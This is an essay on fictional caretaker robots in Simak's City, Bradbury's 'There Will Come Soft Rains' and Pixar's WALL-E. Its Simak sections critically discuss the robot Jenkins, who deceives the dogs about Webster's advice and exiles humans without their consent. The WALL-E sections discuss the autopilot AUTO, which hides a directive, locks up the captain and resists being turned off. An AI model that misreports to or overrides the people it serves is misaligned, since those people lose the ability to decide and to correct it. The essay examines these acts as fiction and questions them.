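# Robot caretakers on an Earth without people, from Simak's City to WALL-E and A Psalm for the Wild-Built

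## What Jenkins looks after in Simak's City

*City* is a science fiction novel by the American writer Clifford D. Simak (1904–1988) about the slow disappearance of human beings from the Earth and the animals and machines that live on after them. Its longest-lived character is Jenkins, a robot who starts out as a family's butler and is still at the family's house many thousands of years later, after the family has gone. He is an early example of the caretaker robot, a machine that goes on looking after a place or its living creatures when the people it served are gone. In Ray Bradbury's short story "There Will Come Soft Rains" (1950), the caretaker is an automatic house, and in Pixar's film *WALL-E* (2008) it is a small robot that tidies rubbish. The robots in Becky Chambers's novella *A Psalm for the Wild-Built* (2021) gave up serving people altogether. Jenkins works on a post-human Earth,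 meaning one that humans have left or died out on. "Posthuman" can also describe people whom technology has enhanced beyond recognition, and *City* has some of those too.

A critic who connects a later robot with Jenkins may be claiming influence, which needs evidence such as a statement or a letter, or only noticing a likeness. Simak's relations with Isaac Asimov, the best-known robot writer of the period, illustrate both. Robert Silverberg's 1995 essay *Introduction to Clifford Simak's City* tells how the teenage Asimov wrote to a magazine to complain about a Simak story. Simak wrote to ask him politely what was wrong with it, and Asimov reread the story and apologised. The two corresponded for decades, and Asimov openly imitated Simak's literary approach, so there is evidence that Simak influenced him. In Black Gate's *Stories the Dogs Tell*, Mark R. Kelly asks whether Asimov's robots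 influenced Simak's and answers "Not noticeably", but he is judging only by how the robots behave in the stories.

### Eight stories, some notes and a ninth story

Simak was a newspaperman who wrote fiction on the side from 1931. He worked at the *Minneapolis Star* from 1939 until he retired in 1976. The SF Encyclopedia's entry *Simak, Clifford D* calls him "the finest pastoral elegist of his genre". Pastoral science fiction tends to be about country life and quiet encounters rather than cities and conquest, and Simak usually set his in some version of the rural Wisconsin where he grew up.

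*City* is a fix-up, a novel assembled from stories first published separately, often with new linking passages. Seven of its stories appeared in the magazine *Astounding Science Fiction* between May 1944 and December 1947. The eighth, "The Simple Way", appeared in a lesser magazine, *Fantastic Adventures*, in January 1951 under the title "The Trouble with Ants". John W. Campbell, the editor of *Astounding*, had turned it down, though some accounts wrongly place all eight stories in his magazine. Simak remembered Campbell writing that "we had enough of the series". Silverberg reports that other writers suspected Campbell would not print a story with so little hope for human beings. Peter Sýkora (2021), in *Post-dog tales about human extinction*, extends the suspicion to the fourth story, "Desertion", which Campbell also refused at first. Sýkora offers this as a hypothesis, which he thinks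 Simak's journals and Campbell's letters might settle.

When Gnome Press published the book in 1952, Simak added a preface and notes by dog scholars of the far future. These scholars treat the stories as old legends of doubtful origin and argue over whether humans ever existed. One of them, the eccentric Tige, thinks they might have. The ninth story, "Epilog", appeared in 1973, more than twenty years after the eighth, in an anthology in Campbell's memory. Many later editions include it.

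### How the people leave and the dogs get hands

In the first story, cheap atomic power, private aircraft and farming without soil lead people to leave the cities, and families such as the Websters settle on country estates. The larger departure begins on Jupiter, where a scientist named Fowler and his old dog are changed into "lopers", one of the planet's native animals, and go out on the surface. Both find existence so much richer that neither wants to go back. After five years, Fowler returns to tell everyone. Tyler Webster, who heads the world government, can stop the news only by killing him, but no human being has killed another for 125 years, and Webster refuses to do it. Most people then move to Jupiter and become lopers too.

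About five thousand people stay behind in Geneva, the last city, where they grow bored and turn to artificial dreams or suspended animation. In the sixth story, "Hobbies", Jon Webster seals the city off with its inhabitants inside and puts himself to sleep. A few people remain outside, and their descendants become important later in the book.

An earlier Webster, Bruce, operates on dogs so that they can speak and gives them contact lenses so that they can read. Science fiction readers now call this uplift, the raising of an animal species to human-like intelligence. Sýkora quotes the passage in which a Webster explains that dogs have two handicaps, no speech and no hands, and that if these were reversed "we might be dogs and dogs be men". Surgery can give the dogs speech but not hands, so the Websters assign robots to serve as their hands.

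The arrangement spreads until, in "The Simple Way", every dog has a robot, as do many other animals, including a raccoon called Archie. By the time the scholars write their notes, the dogs have forgotten where the robots came from. Because the robots suit them so well, they assume that dogs must have invented them. Kelly compares this reasoning to that of creationists who suppose that the universe exists for humanity's sake.

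### From butler to guardian

Jenkins first appears in the second story, "Huddling Place", as butler to Jerome Webster, a surgeon. Kelly finds Simak's robots "elegant, serene servants", but he also quotes the story's description of estate life, with "robots in place of serfs". The SF Encyclopedia entry praises Jenkins as "excellently depicted" but objects that his behaviour in the early sections is "uncomfortably Stepin-Fetchit-like". Stepin Fetchit was the stage name of a Black American film comedian of the 1920s and 1930s who played shuffling, slow-witted servants that later audiences saw as a racist caricature. The objection is fair, because Simak gave a machine the manners of a human servant class, with their racial history, as if they were charming.

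Yet in "Huddling Place" this deferential butler makes a crucial decision by himself. Juwain, a Martian philosopher close to finishing work of great value to humankind, needs an operation that only Jerome can perform. Jerome has grown so afraid of leaving home that he was uneasy even seeing his son off. Daryl Coats (2019), in *City by Clifford D. Simak*, recounts that a ship comes to take Jerome to Mars and Jenkins does not tell him, because the robot believes his master would never leave the house. Juwain dies. Alan Brown (2019), in *Gone to the Dogs*, and Kelly both attribute the failure to Jerome's agoraphobia and omit the butler's part in it. Their explanation is incomplete, because Jenkins acted on his guess without asking Jerome, even though his long knowledge of the man made the guess reasonable.

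By "Hobbies", almost two thousand years after the move to Jupiter, Jenkins still keeps the Webster house, but he now also guides the dogs, who have begun to civilise other animals and who listen at night for "cobblies", creatures from parallel worlds. When Jon Webster visits, he sees a peaceful society forming and decides that it will do better without people. He seals Geneva to keep humans from guiding the dogs, but Jenkins, a robot, continues to guide them. Fletcher Vredenburgh, in Black Gate's *A World Gone to the Dogs*, observes that Jenkins presides over the dogs as he once presided over the human home, and that by the end of the book he alone knows what really happened to humankind.

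### The removal of the humans in "Aesop"

Another five thousand years pass before "Aesop". The dogs' rules, called Canons, forbid all killing, and animals that would once have hunted eat at feeding stations. The dogs have forgotten the word "man", so they call the few humans living outside Geneva "websters". Jenkins is about seven thousand years old and has a new body that the dogs gave him.

A young webster reinvents the bow and arrow and accidentally kills a bird with it. Then a cobbly crosses over from its own world and kills a wolf, and the same boy drives it off. Jenkins, whose new body has a telepathic sense, reads in the cobbly's mind how to pass from one world to another. He uses this to take the websters off the Earth for good.

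Jenkins's reasoning is easy to infer. The dogs' peace depends on nobody killing, yet this boy, who grew up in that peace long after anyone had made a weapon, made one anyway. Killing therefore cannot be just a habit people learn from each other, and good examples will not cure them of it. Brown describes Jenkins as despairing of humanity ever unlearning violence, and in Vredenburgh's account the episode convinces him "once and for all" that humans have no place beside the dogs.

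Jenkins's argument is weaker than he thinks. It rests on one boy killing one bird by accident. The boy also drove off the creature that had killed on purpose, so Jenkins is removing the dogs' one proven defender along with the danger. Brown and Coats both describe the removal as something Jenkins does to the websters, and neither mentions the websters agreeing to it.

Jenkins's plans for them are less clear. In Brown's reading, he takes the humans to the cobblies' world partly to get rid of the cobblies, which would make the humans soldiers as well as exiles. Sýkora reads the removal more kindly, as a compromise that gives the species a fresh world where it can run through its history again. Jenkins goes with them and stays away for five thousand years, but they die out. Robert J. Ewald, who wrote a book on Simak, dates their disappearance to four thousand years before the next story, in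 a passage that the Simak Bibliography reprints on its page *The Simple Way*. If he is right, Jenkins spent most of his absence with nobody left to look after.

### What Jenkins tells the dogs in "The Simple Way"

Jenkins comes home to a different problem, which began thousands of years earlier when a human mutant named Joe helped a colony of ants stay active all year round. Joe watched them develop carts and chimneys, then kicked the anthill over for fun. The ants kept going, and they are now putting up a single building that already covers the area of a township and will in time cover the Earth. They use tiny, flea-like machines to draw the animals' robots away to work on it.

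Homer, the leader of the dogs, first consults the wild robots, which people left behind when they went to Jupiter. The robots have lived on their own ever since, pursuing science and engineering much as their makers did, and they eventually build starships and leave. One of them, Andrew, is old enough to remember humans and can explain about Joe, but he has no remedy. Homer then turns to Jenkins, who goes to Geneva and wakes Jon Webster, the only authority he has ever known.

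Webster finds the question simple and answers that you poison ants with a slow-acting bait that they carry back to the nest. Jenkins thanks him and lets him go back to sleep. He then tells the dogs that the websters had no answer, and the dogs give up the Earth to the ants and move to other worlds.

What Jenkins tells the dogs is literally false, but there is a good deal to say in his defence. Ewald points out that the dogs have no chemistry and have killed nothing for five thousand years, "not even a flea". Poison was of no use to them, and by "no answer" Jenkins may have meant no answer that a dog could accept. He might also have feared that if the dogs did accept poison, they would use it on the next rival species too.

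The trouble is that Jenkins settles the matter for the dogs. The critics do not quite agree about who gives up the Earth. In Brown's retelling, Jenkins is horrified at the thought of mass killing and "decides the dogs will have to lose a world". Ewald credits the dogs, as a superior species that has learned to solve its problems by moving away, and Sýkora also says that they go because they do not want to break their highest rule. Brown's version fits the events better, because nobody told the dogs about the poison and so they never turned it down. Ewald and Sýkora may well be right about what the dogs would have said, and Jenkins probably was too. But he had also been fairly sure that Jerome Webster would not want to board the ship to Mars, and he was wrong.

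### Whether he protects the dogs or keeps them dependent

The case that Jenkins and his fellow robots keep the dogs dependent starts with the dogs' lack of hands. They cannot pick up a tool without a robot's help, which leaves their civilisation vulnerable, and the ants exploit this by taking the robots and leaving the dogs alone. Robots also provide some of the food at the feeding stations. When something goes badly wrong, the dogs' leader looks for an old robot to tell him what to do.

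However, the dogs also do a great deal that nobody planned for them. They write their own Canons and extend their peace to wolves and raccoons. Even before the ants become a threat, they have set up a lottery to send settlers to other worlds, because a planet where nothing kills anything soon fills up. The new body they give Jenkins suggests that they look after him too. He doesn't try to hold on to them, and he stays behind when they leave the Earth.

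The dogs' need for hands is real, but the Websters built it into the scheme before Jenkins had any say, and he gains nothing by it. He does control knowledge. He is the one who remembers what humans were, and he knows why the last free websters vanished and what Jon Webster advised. He hides at least that advice from the dogs. This keeps them innocent, as he wants, but it also means they cannot check his judgment. One small result is the scholars' notes, in which learned dogs argue about whether Man existed.

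### Simak's motive and the critics' attention

Simak seems to have seen nothing sinister in any of this. Many years later, in remarks that Silverberg quotes, he said he wrote the series in "revulsion against mass killing" and as a protest against war. He had made the dogs and robots into the kind of people he would like to live with, and they had to be dogs or robots "because people were not that kind of folks". Writers can tidy their motives in hindsight, but these fit the dates, since the first four stories came out in 1944. They also help to explain why Simak treats Jenkins so gently, since an author who wants a world where nobody can imagine mass killing will sympathise with a robot who declines to explain it.

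Silverberg concludes that the book is "basically an excursion into misanthropy". Gerry Canavan (2016), in *After Humanity*, disagrees with readings of that sort. He considers *City* together with Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Galápagos* and finds "submerged humanisms" beneath the anti-humanism and cosmic pessimism of both. Jenkins is good evidence for this view. Humans built him, and the rule against killing that he guards was theirs first. Tyler Webster let his species go rather than break it, and the dogs have only extended it from people to fleas. However, Canavan's summary of his argument covers human extinction and the intelligent species that come afterwards, and does not mention robots.

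Sýkora focuses on how humanity disappears. He calls it a voluntary, hedonistic extinction, in which people give up their humanity for paradise, and he thinks "Desertion" would have been a better title for the whole book. He compares Fowler's experience on Jupiter with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's hopes for enhanced human beings, and he writes a good deal about the dogs and their rule against killing. Robots appear in his article mainly as the dogs' hands. He discusses "Aesop" at some length without mentioning that Jenkins takes the humans away. Reviewers and Ewald give Jenkins the most attention, but they retell what he does and seldom ask whether he had the right to do it.

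Sýkora describes "Epilog" as the robot's own story, and in it Jenkins has outlasted nearly everything he looked after. The dogs have gone. The ants' building covers the Earth except for some meadow around Webster House, where Jenkins lives with his memories and some mice. One day he notices a crack in the building's wall. Inside he finds that the ants have gone too, leaving rows of anthills, each with a sculpture of a kicking foot on top.

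At the end, the old servant Jenkins is keeping house for mice when a starship lands and Andrew, the wild robot, steps out. Andrew tells him that there are other worlds, some with life on them, and that there is work to do. Ewald, in a passage on the Simak Bibliography's page *Epilog*, sees this as a chance for Jenkins to "be of service again", and thinks that by now he has become almost human. The invitation is odd coming from a wild robot, whose kind had managed for so long without masters (Simak returned to liberated robots in his 1972 novel *A Choice of Gods*). Jenkins accepts, and as he leaves the house he wishes he could weep, which a robot cannot do.

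## Bradbury's automatic house and upkeep without judgment

The automatic house in Ray Bradbury's "There Will Come Soft Rains" also goes on working, cooking, cleaning and announcing the time after a nuclear blast has killed its family, but it makes none of the large decisions that Jenkins makes. Whether it counts as a caretaker depends on whether caretaking requires judgment. Routine upkeep means doing set tasks when a clock or sensor prompts them, no matter who is there, while caretaking with judgment means working out what a place or creature needs now and changing the work to suit. Jenkins started with routine upkeep, as a butler, and moved on to work that required judgment.

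### Two versions and three dates

Two versions of the story appeared in the same week of May 1950. One was in the magazine *Collier's*, in an issue that the Locus index dates to 6 May. The other, titled *August 2026: There Will Come Soft Rains* (Bradbury, 1950), is the second-to-last chapter of *The Martian Chronicles*, his fix-up about people settling on Mars. In the chapter before it, "The Long Years", a robot family on Mars keeps up its domestic evenings after the man who built it has died. Readers of the book therefore encounter the house just after seeing other machines carry on in much the same way.

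The magazine version opens with a short passage, described in SuperSummary's study guide *There Will Come Soft Rains*, in which a couple and their two children live contentedly among "books that talked" and beds that make themselves. Bradbury dropped this passage from the book version, which opens with a clock singing in an empty living room. Readers of the book see the house working before they find out what happened to the people.

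The story's date also changed, from 28 April 1985 in *Collier's* to 4 August 2026 in the book. The 1997 American edition moved all the book's dates 31 years later, as Author Wars' *The Martian Chronicles* notes, which puts the fire in August 2057. A later British printing keeps the original dates, from January 1999 to October 2026.

The story drew new attention on the real 4 August 2026, along with disagreement about how long the house has been alone. NPR's *Today is the day after Ray Bradbury's post-apocalyptic world* (2026) sets it the day after a nuclear war. The Lamp's review essay *The House Does Not Need You* says the family has been dead for months. Bradbury mentions only "many quiet days" of baths and dishwashing. A reader on the Straight Dope message board, in the thread *Today is August 4, 2026, in the city of Allendale, California*, estimates days or weeks, because the family dog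 is alive and the bacon is still fresh. This seems about right. The same reader points out that in *The Martian Chronicles* the war broke out more than twenty years earlier, and attributes the mismatch to fitting a separate story into the book. A very long war might also explain it. Either way, the house has run by itself for a tiny fraction of the time that Jenkins has.

### The last day of the house

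At seven the clock calls everyone to get up. The stove makes eight pieces of toast, eight eggs, sixteen slices of bacon, two coffees and two glasses of milk. A voice from the kitchen ceiling announces the date and the city, Allendale, California, and mentions a birthday, a wedding anniversary and some bills. Another voice sends the family off to school and work. The garage door opens for the car, stays open for a long while, then closes. At half past eight a metal wedge scrapes the breakfast into the sink.

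Robot mice come out of the walls at a quarter past nine to clean the floors. Bradbury waits until ten to reveal that this is the only house left standing in a city of rubble that glows with radioactivity at night. The garden sprinklers then wet the west wall. The blast has burned it black except for five patches of paint, in the shapes of a man mowing the lawn, a woman picking flowers, a boy, a girl and the ball they were throwing.

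At noon a dog comes in and dies, and a little over two hours later the mice have disposed of its body. The house keeps to its afternoon schedule. Card tables unfold on the patio with martinis and egg-salad sandwiches, then fold away at four with the food and drinks untouched. The nursery walls play the children's film of African animals. A hot bath fills, the house serves and clears dinner, a lit cigar burns down in its stand, and the beds warm up.

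At five past nine a voice asks Mrs. McClellan which poem she would like. When she doesn't answer, it offers to choose one at random, then says it recalls that the one it has picked was her favourite. The poem is Sara Teasdale's "There Will Come Soft Rains" (1918), in which the birds and trees would not mind if humankind "perished utterly" in a war. The voice reads it aloud and gives no sign that it applies to the McClellans.

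An hour later the wind drives a tree bough through the kitchen window, and a bottle of cleaning solvent breaks over the stove, starting a fire. The house shuts its doors and sprays water until its reserve runs out. It then pumps green chemical foam from the attic, which works until the fire reaches the attic and destroys the "brain" that controls the pumps. In the last moments, some voices scream about the fire while others announce the time. An umbrella goes in and out at the front door, and the stove cooks ten dozen eggs. By dawn only one wall is standing, and a voice inside it keeps repeating the correct date, August 5, 2026.

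### A dog at the kitchen door

At noon a dog arrives, once large but now thin and covered in sores. The front door recognises its voice and opens. The dog runs upstairs and yelps at each door, then comes down and scratches at the kitchen door. The stove inside is making pancakes, but the door stays shut. The dog runs in circles, bites its tail and dies. It lies in the parlour for an hour until the mice detect decay. By a quarter past two the body has gone, and sparks are flying up the chimney from the incinerator in the cellar.

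Bradbury's dog cannot ask for food or turn a handle, the two handicaps that the Websters set out to overcome in *City*. The house is full of machinery that could have served the dog as the robots serve Simak's dogs. It recognises the dog well enough to let it in, and it makes pancakes for people who are no longer there to eat them, but it has no instruction to feed them to a starving animal.

Food would probably not have saved the dog. *August 2026*, an essay by Welch D. Everman, attributes its death to radiation poisoning, which fits the sores. But a caretaker that could not cure the dog could still have fed it or stayed with it. In *City*, Jenkins does much more than that for his dogs.

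Critics tend to blame the house for its treatment of the dog. LitCharts' *There Will Come Soft Rains* calls the house callous and more concerned with the mud on the floor than with the dog's needs. Everman finds the disposal of the body cold and efficient. The house does respond more quickly to the mud than to the dog's hunger, but "callous" goes too far, because only something able to care can be callous. The mice remove the body as they remove dust and fragments of leaf, and nothing suggests they can tell the difference.

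### What the house knows and what it can change

Jenkins always knows that his people have gone. It is harder to tell whether Bradbury's house knows, because the story gives conflicting signs. Bradbury writes that the dog, searching upstairs, was "at last realizing, as the house realized, that only silence was here". If this is literal, the house has understood something. Yet at nine that evening it still asks Mrs. McClellan to choose a poem. The two passages are consistent if the house registers silence, as a microphone would, without concluding that anyone is dead. Everman similarly holds that the house does not know its people are gone, although it seems to have "a kind of electronic awareness".

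The reviewer in The Lamp goes too far in arguing that the machines miss nobody because "they never noticed we were there in the first place". The house has kept a record of Mrs. McClellan's favourite poem, and it can tell the family dog from the foxes and cats that it shuts out, but it has no use for this information beyond the task in hand.

The house can also adjust its work, up to a point. It recommends raincoats when it rains, picks a poem when nobody chooses, and switches from water to chemicals when the water fails. A designer could have prepared all these responses in advance. Unlike Jenkins, who turns from serving a family to guiding the dogs, the house never drops a task when the reason for it has gone.

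This inability helps to destroy the house. The reserve water that runs out during the fire "had filled baths and washed dishes for many quiet days", although nobody was left to use them. A caretaker who understood that the family was dead would have saved the water and might have put the fire out before it reached the attic.

Hardly anyone benefits from the work in the meantime. The food goes down the drain, and the house frightens off even a sparrow that touches the window, though the garden gets watered and the dog has a roof for the last few minutes of its life. The breakfasts are waste without people to eat them, so the house depends on the McClellans more than an ordinary house would. This counts against Everman's argument that the automatic house had already made human beings superfluous and that the bomb only completed the process. The house also doesn't manage very well without the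 family, since it burns down at what seems to be its first serious accident.

Everman more convincingly connects the house with the bomb as products of the same technology. That connection doesn't necessarily make Bradbury an enemy of machines. His biographer Jonathan Eller, in Library of America's *Jonathan R. Eller on Ray Bradbury*, maintains that he mistrusted the people who control technology rather than technology itself. The story supports this view, since the house was only making breakfast and somebody else dropped the bomb.

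### Caretaker or mechanism

A fair amount in the story supports calling the house a caretaker. It protects the building, keeps it clean and remembers what its owners liked. When the fire starts, it uses every means it has to fight it. Bradbury also describes the house as if it had feelings. The clock sings as if it were afraid that nobody would get up, the mice are angry about the mud, and during the fire the last few mice go out "bravely" to carry away the ashes.

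But Bradbury describes the fire in the same way, calling it "clever" and having it feed on paintings by Picasso and Matisse as if they were delicacies. Readers don't take this to mean that the fire has a mind, so his description of the mice as angry is poor evidence that the house has one.

The most direct statement of the opposing view is a passage that compares the house to an altar with ten thousand attendants. Bradbury writes that the gods have gone away and the ritual continues "senselessly, uselessly". This is the narrator's own judgment, so it is hard to dismiss, although some copies of the story lack the passage. The scene in which voices announce the time while the house burns also supports this view. AI StopWatch's *There Will Come Soft Rains* (2026), a post by a former English teacher, calls the house "a tireless butler and nanny rolled into one" but finds nothing behind the performance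 except relays and memory tapes.

The house is better read as a mechanism. It is still a caretaker robot in the basic sense, because it goes on looking after a place, but it only carries out routine upkeep. It therefore can't help the dog, and it can't be blamed for failing to. The house could never have decided that its family was bad for the neighbourhood and taken them to another world, or withheld advice from the dog for the dog's own good. Jenkins made decisions like these, and he is responsible for them because they were acts of judgment.

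### Bradbury and Simak side by side

Jenkins first appeared in 1944, and "Hobbies" and "Aesop", the stories in which he guides the dogs and removes the humans, date from 1946 and 1947. Bradbury's story followed in May 1950, eight months before "The Simple Way" and two years before *City* became a book. Both writers were turning magazine stories into fix-ups at almost the same time. Bradbury could easily have read the Jenkins stories in *Astounding*, but none of the Bradbury critics discussed here cites a letter or remark showing that he drew on them.

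Bradbury himself gave a different origin for the story. In an introduction to it for a 1984 anthology, he wrote that he had seen a photograph of a wall in Hiroshima with the shadows of people killed by the bomb. The silhouettes of the McClellans clearly come from that photograph. Simak also said that he was writing against mass killing, though the first four City stories came out before Hiroshima. A shared horror of war would explain why both men wrote about an empty Earth, even if neither borrowed from the other. It also fits what Bradbury told NPR in 2004, that he made warnings and did not "predict a cataclysm".

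The part of *City* most like Bradbury's story is "Epilog", in which the robot Jenkins keeps house in an almost empty world with only mice for company. Simak published it in 1973, after Bradbury's story, so if either writer borrowed from the other, it was Simak. But he had put Jenkins in that house decades earlier, and the mice in "Epilog" are real animals, not robots like Bradbury's.

Bradbury and Simak appear together more often in anthologies than in criticism. *The Wesleyan Anthology of Science Fiction*, a large teaching collection chosen by the editors of the journal *Science Fiction Studies*, prints one story by each. According to the contents list in the University of Saskatchewan's *Wesleyan Anthology Of Science Fiction*, these are Bradbury's "There Will Come Soft Rains" and Simak's "Desertion", the Jupiter story, in which the robot butler Jenkins does not appear. The editors also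 group the stories by theme, with Bradbury's under apocalypse and Simak's under evolution and environment. Neither is under artificial life-forms, where they put Asimov's robot story "Reason". Students whose course assigns both stories, as Bowdoin's *Short Stories for WSF 2022* does, would read about the automatic house but not about Jenkins.

*The Science Fiction Hall of Fame* (1970), which Silverberg edited, has the opposite gap. It includes "Huddling Place", which features Jenkins, but its Bradbury story is "Mars Is Heaven!", which has no automatic house.

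Critics mention Simak and Bradbury together only in passing. C. A. Amantea's review in KRAB Archive, *The Wesleyan Anthology of Science Fiction*, lists both among former heroes who now seem bad and calls Bradbury's story of the house "flat and wooden", but does not compare it with anything of Simak's. The SF Encyclopedia ranks Simak as a pastoral elegist and, in its entry *Bradbury, Ray*, places Bradbury in "an older, Pastoral tradition", without linking the two. AI StopWatch's description of the house as a butler comes closest to Jenkins, but the post does not mention Simak.

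## WALL-E and the robot nobody switched off

Bradbury's automatic house keeps running because nobody is left to stop it, and Pixar's animated film *WALL-E* (2008) grew out of much the same idea. Its director and co-writer, Andrew Stanton, traces the film to a lunch in 1994, while Pixar was making *Toy Story*. In Movie Mom's *Director Andrew Stanton on 'Wall·E'* (2008), he recalls asking what would happen if people left Earth and "somebody forgot to turn the last robot off". He thought a machine doing the same thing forever was "the ultimate definition of futility" and the saddest character he had ever heard of.

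Stanton came up with the rubbish after the robot. He explains in Groucho Reviews' *Andrew Stanton* (2008) that he wanted the last robot to be a "lowly janitor" because people's refuse would give it things to be curious about. To explain why rubbish covered the planet, he decided that people had bought too much and invented Buy n Large, the corporation that sold them everything. Stanton says he had no environmental agenda, though many viewers take the film as a warning.

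### Seven hundred years of cubes

In 2105, Buy n Large sends people into space on what it advertises as a five-year cruise and leaves behind thousands of small robots called WALL-Es (Waste Allocation Load Lifter, Earth Class) to clean up. Seven centuries later, only one still works. He scoops rubbish into his chest, presses it into a cube and stacks the cube on a tower the height of a skyscraper. Other machines were meant to collect and burn the cubes, according to M. Keith Booker's essay *WALL-E*, but they broke down long ago. The towers don't seem to do the planet any good, and the plants growing beyond the city at the end of the film apparently grew without his help.

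WALL-E runs on sunlight and repairs himself with spare parts. Unlike Jenkins, who got his new body from the dogs, he has nobody to give him one. On his way home one evening, he takes the treads off a dead WALL-E unit because his own have worn thin, and when one of his eyes falls off, he finds another on his shelves.

WALL-E lives in a broken-down truck that used to transport WALL-E units. According to Typeset in the Future's *WALL·E* (2018), the racks where the other robots once slept now hold his collection. It includes cigarette lighters, a spork and a Rubik's Cube, and when he finds a diamond ring in its box, he throws away the ring and keeps the box. In the evenings he watches a tape of the 1969 musical *Hello, Dolly!*, from which he has learned that people in love hold hands. Pixar's website describes his personality as "one little glitch".

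WALL-E's only companion is a cockroach. Pixar's staff called it Hal, after the film producer Hal Roach and the computer HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. WALL-E whistles for it to come indoors before a sandstorm and unwraps a sponge cake for it to sleep in. His job doesn't require this care, and Bradbury's house did less for the dog. But the cockroach hardly needs a caretaker, since it survives being run over and shot at.

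### The plant in the old boot

A seedling is a better test of whether WALL-E's task has turned into care, because it is fragile and his job is to crush what he finds. He discovers it inside a refrigerator that he has cut in half. He lifts it out with the soil around it, puts it in an old boot and brushes the dirt off its leaves.

WALL-E saves the plant's life, but mostly out of curiosity. He also rescues sporks, and he takes the plant home with the rest of the day's finds. Keeping the soil suggests that he sees it needs something a spork doesn't, but the film never shows him watering it. He soon gives it to EVE, a sleek white probe he wants to impress, who has come to look for vegetation. She locks it inside her body and shuts down. The captain of her ship is the first character to water the plant, after it has begun to wilt.

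He looks after EVE much more deliberately. While she is shut down he holds an umbrella over her in a thunderstorm, and when lightning strikes him he fetches another umbrella. Earlier he builds a statue of her out of the rubbish he is supposed to clear. *Wall-E* (2012), an essay on Tor.com, finds more passion and humanity in that gesture than in almost anything the film's humans do.

Booker doubts that WALL-E ever quite stops being a machine, since he has obediently compacted rubbish for seven centuries, and wonders whether *Hello, Dolly!* has simply programmed him to behave romantically. A scene near the end helps to answer this. After a machine on the ship has crushed WALL-E, EVE rebuilds him with parts from his truck, and he starts up without his memory. He presses his whole collection into a cube, drives over the cockroach without stopping and goes back to stacking rubbish. The first time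 he ran over it, he reversed in horror. He has the same kind of body and the same orders as before, but he cares about nothing until EVE takes his hand and he recovers.

His care therefore came from what he had learned and grown attached to, not from his task. Booker may still be right that WALL-E learned love from a musical, but people also pick up their ideas of romance from films, and we don't usually take this as proof that they feel nothing.

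### The autopilot's order

The passengers' ship, the Axiom, also has a machine that nobody switched off. AUTO, the autopilot, is a ship's wheel with a red eye in the middle. It looks after the passengers on the orders of a man who must have died centuries ago, though it isn't strictly a caretaker robot, because its people are still on board. Chairs carry the passengers about and robots bring them meals in cups. They have become so fat and weak that they can't walk, and a man who falls out of his chair has to lie there until someone helps him. The novelist Kim Stanley Robinson, in Marketplace's *Ten years later, what we learned from WALL-E*, calls them "essentially like infants".

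Under the original plan, once a probe found a living plant, the captain would put it into a scanner called the holo-detector, and the ship would set its own course for Earth. But in 2110 Shelby Forthright, the head of Buy n Large, sent the autopilots a secret message. He said that the clean-up had failed, that Earth was too toxic to live on, and that it would be easier for everyone to stay in space. In directive A113, he ordered the autopilots to take control of everything and not to return. (A1-13 was the classroom at the California Institute of the Arts where Stanton and several other Pixar directors learned animation, according to Typeset in the Future.) Apparently nobody told WALL-E, who has kept cleaning for almost seven hundred years since the company gave up.

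When EVE brings the plant aboard, AUTO has its assistant steal the plant and send it off in an escape pod set to explode. WALL-E is in the pod and gets out with the plant just before the explosion. The captain, McCrea, then orders AUTO to explain itself, and AUTO plays him Forthright's message. McCrea objects that the message is nearly seven hundred years old and that the plant proves it wrong. AUTO answers that this is irrelevant and that on the Axiom he will survive. "I don't want to survive," McCrea shouts. "I want to live!" AUTO locks him in his quarters.

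After argument fails, McCrea tricks AUTO. He stands in front of a projected picture of the plant and pretends to hold it, and when AUTO comes to take it, he grabs the wheel and hangs on. He presses the button that raises the holo-detector. AUTO tips the whole ship sideways, then tries to lower the detector again, crushing WALL-E, who has wedged himself underneath to keep it up. McCrea gets to his feet, walks across the bridge and turns AUTO off by flicking its switch to manual.

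Typeset in the Future fairly describes AUTO as a machine "following its programming too literally" rather than a true villain. The order was sensible enough if Earth really was poisonous in 2110, but AUTO has no way to reconsider it in light of new evidence. The ship still sends out probes every year, although AUTO would never act on anything they found.

Like AUTO, Jenkins hides things from those he looks after and believes he is keeping them safe. But he decides for himself that the dogs shouldn't hear about poison, while AUTO keeps its secret because it is following an order in the message. In this respect AUTO is closer to Bradbury's house, which also keeps following instructions that no longer make sense. AUTO also does its passengers more harm than Jenkins does the dogs, who at least write their own laws and plan to settle other worlds.

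### Westfahl's comparison with *City*

The science fiction scholar Gary Westfahl (2008) compared the film with Simak's *City* in *Aye, Robot*, a Locus Online review published two days after the American release. WALL-E and his cockroach reminded him of the book, which he described as a story about a robot who carries on in the company of animals after all the humans have left. He thought some of the early scenes achieved "a sort of Simakian poignancy", including those where WALL-E puzzles over the Rubik's Cube and rocks himself to sleep among his collectibles. However, he traced the feeling to nostalgia for human technology rather than for "the simple virtues of country life", as in Simak.

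Westfahl reports a likeness but doesn't say that Stanton had read *City* or that anything in the film came from it. WALL-E most resembles the Jenkins of "Epilog", who is alone with his mice, because the Jenkins of the earlier stories has a whole society of dogs to guide and WALL-E has one insect. The two robots also miss different things, since Jenkins remembers the Websters themselves and WALL-E seems to know people only through their belongings and one musical.

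Westfahl's point about technology is right for the opening, but country life comes into the film later. McCrea stays up at night asking the computer about farms and hoedowns, and he goes home determined to grow things, including "pizza plants". Westfahl notices that the passengers end up wanting to farm, fish and walk in the forest, although he doesn't mention Simak again at that point. So the film has some of Simak's pastoral longing, but it is felt by the humans rather than the robot.

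### Whether the robots should have left

Westfahl's main doubt concerns the end credits, which continue the story in pictures. One robot makes a fire for the humans and another digs them a well. Others help a farmer sow and a fisherman cast his net, and join people in putting up a building. Westfahl had thought the whole point was that humans would stop letting robots do their work. He considers that humans and robots may now be equals, but sees people repeating their mistake and heading for another disaster. The Buy n Large logo reappears after the credits, which adds to his suspicion.

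He would have preferred the humans to wave goodbye while the robots flew off in the Axiom. For support he cites Asimov's later novels, in which advanced robots decide that people are better off without them, and "Epilog", which he dates to 1976 although it appeared in 1973. He says one conclusion of "Epilog" is that robots and humans need to live separate lives.

"Epilog" offers only limited support for Westfahl's argument. No humans are left for the robots to separate from, and Jenkins leaves because another robot offers him work. The wild robots of "The Simple Way" support the argument better, since their departure by starship is almost exactly the ending he wanted for the film.

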